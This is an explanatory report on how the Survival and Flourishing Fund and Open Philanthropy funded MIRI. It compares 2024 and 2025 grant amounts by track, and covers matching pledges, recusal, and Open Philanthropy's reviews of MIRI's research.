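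The deadline for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next Main Round was 22 April 2026. The fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks and planned to announce its recommendations in September. No published results could be found as of 5 December 2026, so it is unknown whether MIRI applied or received anything. If MIRI is missing from the results, its new reserves would be an obvious reason for it not to have applied.

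No MIRI fundraiser for late 2026 could be found either. The latest posts on MIRI's updates page in early November did not mention one, though the 2025 fundraiser did not start until December.

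## What the amounts show about funders' judgment

SFF's announcements give an amount for each organisation but no reasons. Since 2024 they have also shown which track recommended the money, but not which Recommender chose MIRI. The fullest public explanation comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025.

The amounts are better evidence of Recommenders' opinions than of Tallinn's. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that Tallinn created SFF largely so that others would make his donation decisions and he would not have to worry that the people he talked to were trying to raise money. Tallinn publishes his priorities, but assessors may support work outside them, according to SFF's FAQ as copied by the grant-listing site Granted AI.

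Tallinn influences how much each Recommender can direct. The three Freedom Track members directed an average of about $4.7 million each in 2025, up from $1.1 million in 2024. That suggests he trusted them, but it doesn't show what he thought of MIRI. The undated $1.6 million that MIRI credits to Tallinn himself is better evidence of his opinion.

### What Recommenders have written about MIRI

In his account of the 2024 round, Zvi was confident MIRI should have support for whatever it thought best, but wrote that "their needs exceeded my budget". He also thought other donors could easily see the case for MIRI. For that reason, he gave less to large, well-known applicants and saved money for those that would struggle to find another funder. He still saw value in giving large applicants a little to show endorsement.

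His main example was METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Freedom Track gave METR $2,000 that year and MIRI $54,000. Both sums fit his description, though either of the track's other two members could have directed them.

Mowshowitz also said the panel had little time. He had well over 100 applications to evaluate and read most of them once. Even with applicants he looked at closely, he usually spent no more than an hour on the phone. He relied heavily on people he trusted and on accomplishments he could check, and admitted that this favoured insiders. The rush probably hurt MIRI, which he already knew well, less than it hurt unknown applicants.

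He was warmer about MIRI in his donor guides than the $54,000 might suggest. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) put MIRI in his top category for confidence, meaning he was sure it was at least a good choice. He strongly believed that MIRI should have money to pursue its own plans, "even when I disagree with their approach", but told readers to give only if those plans matched their own views. He also wrote that an outright pause on AI was nowhere near the best policy at that point. MIRI wants a halt, so this was probably a large part of the disagreement.

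The 2025 entry is almost the same, mainly adding that the book was "at least a modest success on its own terms". Mowshowitz wrote that after the book came out, when the round was already over, so it can't explain the 2025 award. The ratings in both guides are also advice to outside donors, not his valuations for SFF. In 2024 he had equally high confidence in the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the Freedom Track gave it $352,000.

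Oliver Habryka, another well-known Recommender, was on the panel that recommended $543,000 for MIRI in late 2020, when it was still mainly a research organisation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, was a Recommender on the 2024 Main Track, which gave MIRI nothing. SFF does not break either result down by person, so the amounts don't show what Habryka or Alexander thought of MIRI.

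### How MIRI compares with other grantees

MIRI's share of the recommended money rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 4.7% in 2025, when its total was the third largest. The table compares MIRI with the rest of the 2025 top five and with two policy groups that did well in 2024.

| Organisation | 2024 total | 2025 total | 2025, Main Track | 2025, Freedom Track | 2025, Synthetic Mean | Pledge within 2025 total |
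|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $144,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 | none |
| **MIRI** | **$54,000** | **$1,607,000** | **$46,000** | **$1,561,000** | **$0** | **$1,392,000** |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | none |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,311,000 | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | $500,000 |
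| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | $445,000 | $228,000 | $98,000 | none |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 | $527,000 | $38,000 | $0 | $38,000 |

The AI Policy Institute lobbies and runs polls, SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA, and Lightcone runs LessWrong. The Action Fund does political advocacy, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank.

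Reluctance to fund policy work doesn't explain MIRI's small award in 2024. The Main Track gave the two policy groups in the last two rows more than $2.5 million combined that year, but it didn't fund MIRI's policy work.

Large changes between rounds were also common. SecureDNA's total rose almost twelvefold, while the Action Fund's fell by more than half even though the round was much larger overall. The two Main Tracks shared no publicly named member, so some of these changes probably came from different people making the decisions. That explanation is weaker for MIRI, because Mowshowitz and Nell Watson were on the Freedom Track in both years, though the track's anonymous member may have changed.

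### Did funders come to endorse the new strategy?

The 2025 award was nearly three times the largest that SFF had recommended for MIRI when MIRI was mainly a research organisation. It was for general support, and MIRI had announced its change of direction more than a year earlier, so at least one Recommender must have thought that funding an organisation focused on policy and communication was a good use of a lot of money.

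It is much harder to show that funders as a group came to agree with the strategy. MIRI's $543,000 in 2020 was about 15% of that round, three times its share in 2025. In 2025, the Main Track directed only 0.3% of its money to MIRI, and the Fairness Track gave it nothing. Mowshowitz's guides also show that a Recommender could want MIRI funded while disagreeing with its approach. His published opinion barely changed between the two years, but the award grew thirtyfold.

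Some Recommenders may have preferred the kind of research MIRI had cut back. The 2025 Main Track gave $251,000 to the Eisenstat programme, which does mathematical research at MIRI. It also gave $47,000 to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which continues a research agenda MIRI used to fund. That is $1,000 more than it gave MIRI. But these are small projects, and a Recommender can value a small project's first $50,000 highly without preferring its work overall.

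The Freedom Track's support is weak evidence of what its members liked about MIRI. In 2024, Mowshowitz was told to give freedom some weight, but not to exclude other considerations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that Recommenders crossed track boundaries in 2025, and its totals confirm this. Applications flagged for freedom received $11.8 million from the whole panel, while Freedom Track members directed $14 million, so at least $2.2 million of the money they directed must have gone to applications without the flag. SFF does not publish which applications had the flag, so it is unclear whether MIRI's did.

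### A few strong supporters

The 2025 breakdown fits this explanation well. Three Freedom Track members directed $1.56 million, or 97% of MIRI's award, and one of them could have directed all of it, since it is about a third of an average member's budget. As Zvi put it, under SFF's turn-taking algorithm "what mostly matters is finding a champion or champions". The other $46,000 came from the Main Track, which means at least one other Recommender wanted to fund MIRI.

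Such narrow support was not unusual. SecureDNA got 95% of its money from the Main Track, and PIBBSS, a research group, got 99% of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track. The AI Policy Institute had almost the same total as MIRI but much broader support, with large sums from two tracks and some from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

The Freedom Track also funded MIRI in 2024, so strong supporters alone do not explain why the award grew so much in 2025. The track had about four times as much money that year, which would have raised the award to about $230,000 if MIRI's share had stayed at 1.6%, but its share rose to 11%. An existing supporter may have come to value MIRI more, or a new anonymous member may have been enthusiastic about it. The size of MIRI's request and its offer to raise matching donations could also have made a difference.

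### Need, request size and matching

MIRI had a better case that it needed money in 2025, because its reserves had fallen well below two years of spending. Mowshowitz put its need in his highest category in both years, but that category covers any need above about $2 million, so his rating would not show this change.

A large request probably helped less in 2024 than it would have in 2021. In 2021, Recommenders used simple curves that made it difficult to value the first $100,000 highly and further money at nothing. By 2024 they could build the curve from several straight lines. Zvi also went through the applications and adjusted for requests that looked too large. But the request still limits what an organisation can receive, so MIRI could not have got $1.6 million without a large one.

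The matching bonus may matter more. If each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, one-to-one matching can at most double an applicant's value to a Recommender. That can still greatly increase the grant to an applicant close to the cut-off. Suppose a Recommender's curve for MIRI starts at 5.1 and falls in a straight line to zero at $3 million, while the best alternative use of a dollar is worth 5. Without matching, MIRI gets about $59,000. With a full one-to-one match, the bonus is about 1.98 and the grant becomes about $1.5 million, even though the Recommender's opinion of MIRI is the same.

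The effect was probably smaller, because other applicants also had bonuses, which raised the value of the alternatives. Mowshowitz also tried to adjust his curves for matching, and later regretted that this had left the Effective Institutions Project with less than he wanted. Still, the only two Freedom Track awards above $1 million went to MIRI and PIBBSS, and both were mostly pledges. The AI Policy Institute received $584,000 from the same track without a pledge, so an applicant could get a large grant without matching.

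Some evidence suggests that MIRI was not just short of a large grant in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulated what Recommenders would do with another $10 million. It listed only increases of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's basic request. MIRI itself is not listed, and the only entry that names it as a charity is for the Eisenstat programme. In the example above, a fall in the value of the alternatives from 5 to 4.8 would be enough to increase the grant by more than $100,000. MIRI's value to at least one Recommender therefore probably rose by 2025, though its lower reserves could be the reason.

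In the equivalent list for 2025, MIRI's charity would have received $30,000 from another $5 million, or $160,000 from another $15 million. This line is probably for MIRI itself, because it falls among the Ms in a list ordered roughly alphabetically by recipient, while the Eisenstat programme would come under E and normally has two receiving charities. If so, MIRI would have received about 1% of the extra $15 million, far below its 4.7% share of the round, while METR would have received $1,210,000. MIRI's supporters had apparently already given it most of what they wanted to, or most of what it had asked for.

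### MIRI's leaders on the 2025 panel

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six members of the 2025 Main Track. If SFF applied its 2021 recusal rule, neither could direct money to MIRI, and the $46,000 came from the other four. That amount would then understate the support MIRI might have had from six members with no conflict of interest. But recusal is unlikely to explain why the Main Track directed nothing to MIRI in 2024, when neither man was among its named members.

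The average is also uncertain because SFF has not explained whether it entered zeros for Bourgon and Soares or left them out of the calculation. Entering zeros would make MIRI's average across the twelve Recommenders one-sixth lower than the average of the other ten.

Matching may have distorted the average too. The research organisation FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI offered to raise $4 for every dollar of their pledges, which allowed much larger bonuses than MIRI's. Together they received 31% of the money the Synthetic Mean Recommender allocated. So MIRI's zero doesn't mean that the average Recommender thought MIRI worthless, though it also got zero in 2024, before SFF introduced matching.

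Even without recusal, Bourgon and Soares could have directed at most the Main Track's $46,000, or 3% of the award, and could have influenced the Freedom Track only indirectly. According to Zvi, that track's members compared notes only with each other in 2024. But SFF allows Recommenders to talk freely outside the process, so the separation may not have been complete.

### Open Philanthropy's published reasons

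Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI much more thoroughly and published its reasons. For its 2016 grant, it asked technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work on Agent Foundations, mathematical research into how highly reliable AI systems could reason. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That prediction makes the reviews harder to interpret, but MIRI could also use it to explain away almost any bad result.

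Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 because it was unsure of its own assessment and wanted a wider range of approaches in the field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and to compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review.

A year later the foundation committed $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The review concerned MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The foundation had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. It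 was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' views.

Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI while remaining doubtful about MIRI's main work. Nobody could have known about those doubts from the amounts alone, and the amounts in SFF's tables may likewise not show what its funders thought of that work.

By 2019 Open Philanthropy's explanations were shorter. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. The foundation's view of the basic arguments had changed little, but it now set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee's members. This is closer to SFF's method, and it gives outsiders less information about the reasoning behind the amount. The foundation gave another $7,703,750 in 2020.

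The assessments that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made from 2016 to 2019 mostly concern research that is no longer MIRI's priority, so they are a poor guide to the funder's present view of MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. That reservation is more relevant now because public communication has since become one of MIRI's main activities.

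Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. His $10 million gift in 2026 is good evidence that he wanted to support MIRI, but it does not show whether the foundation's staff agreed.
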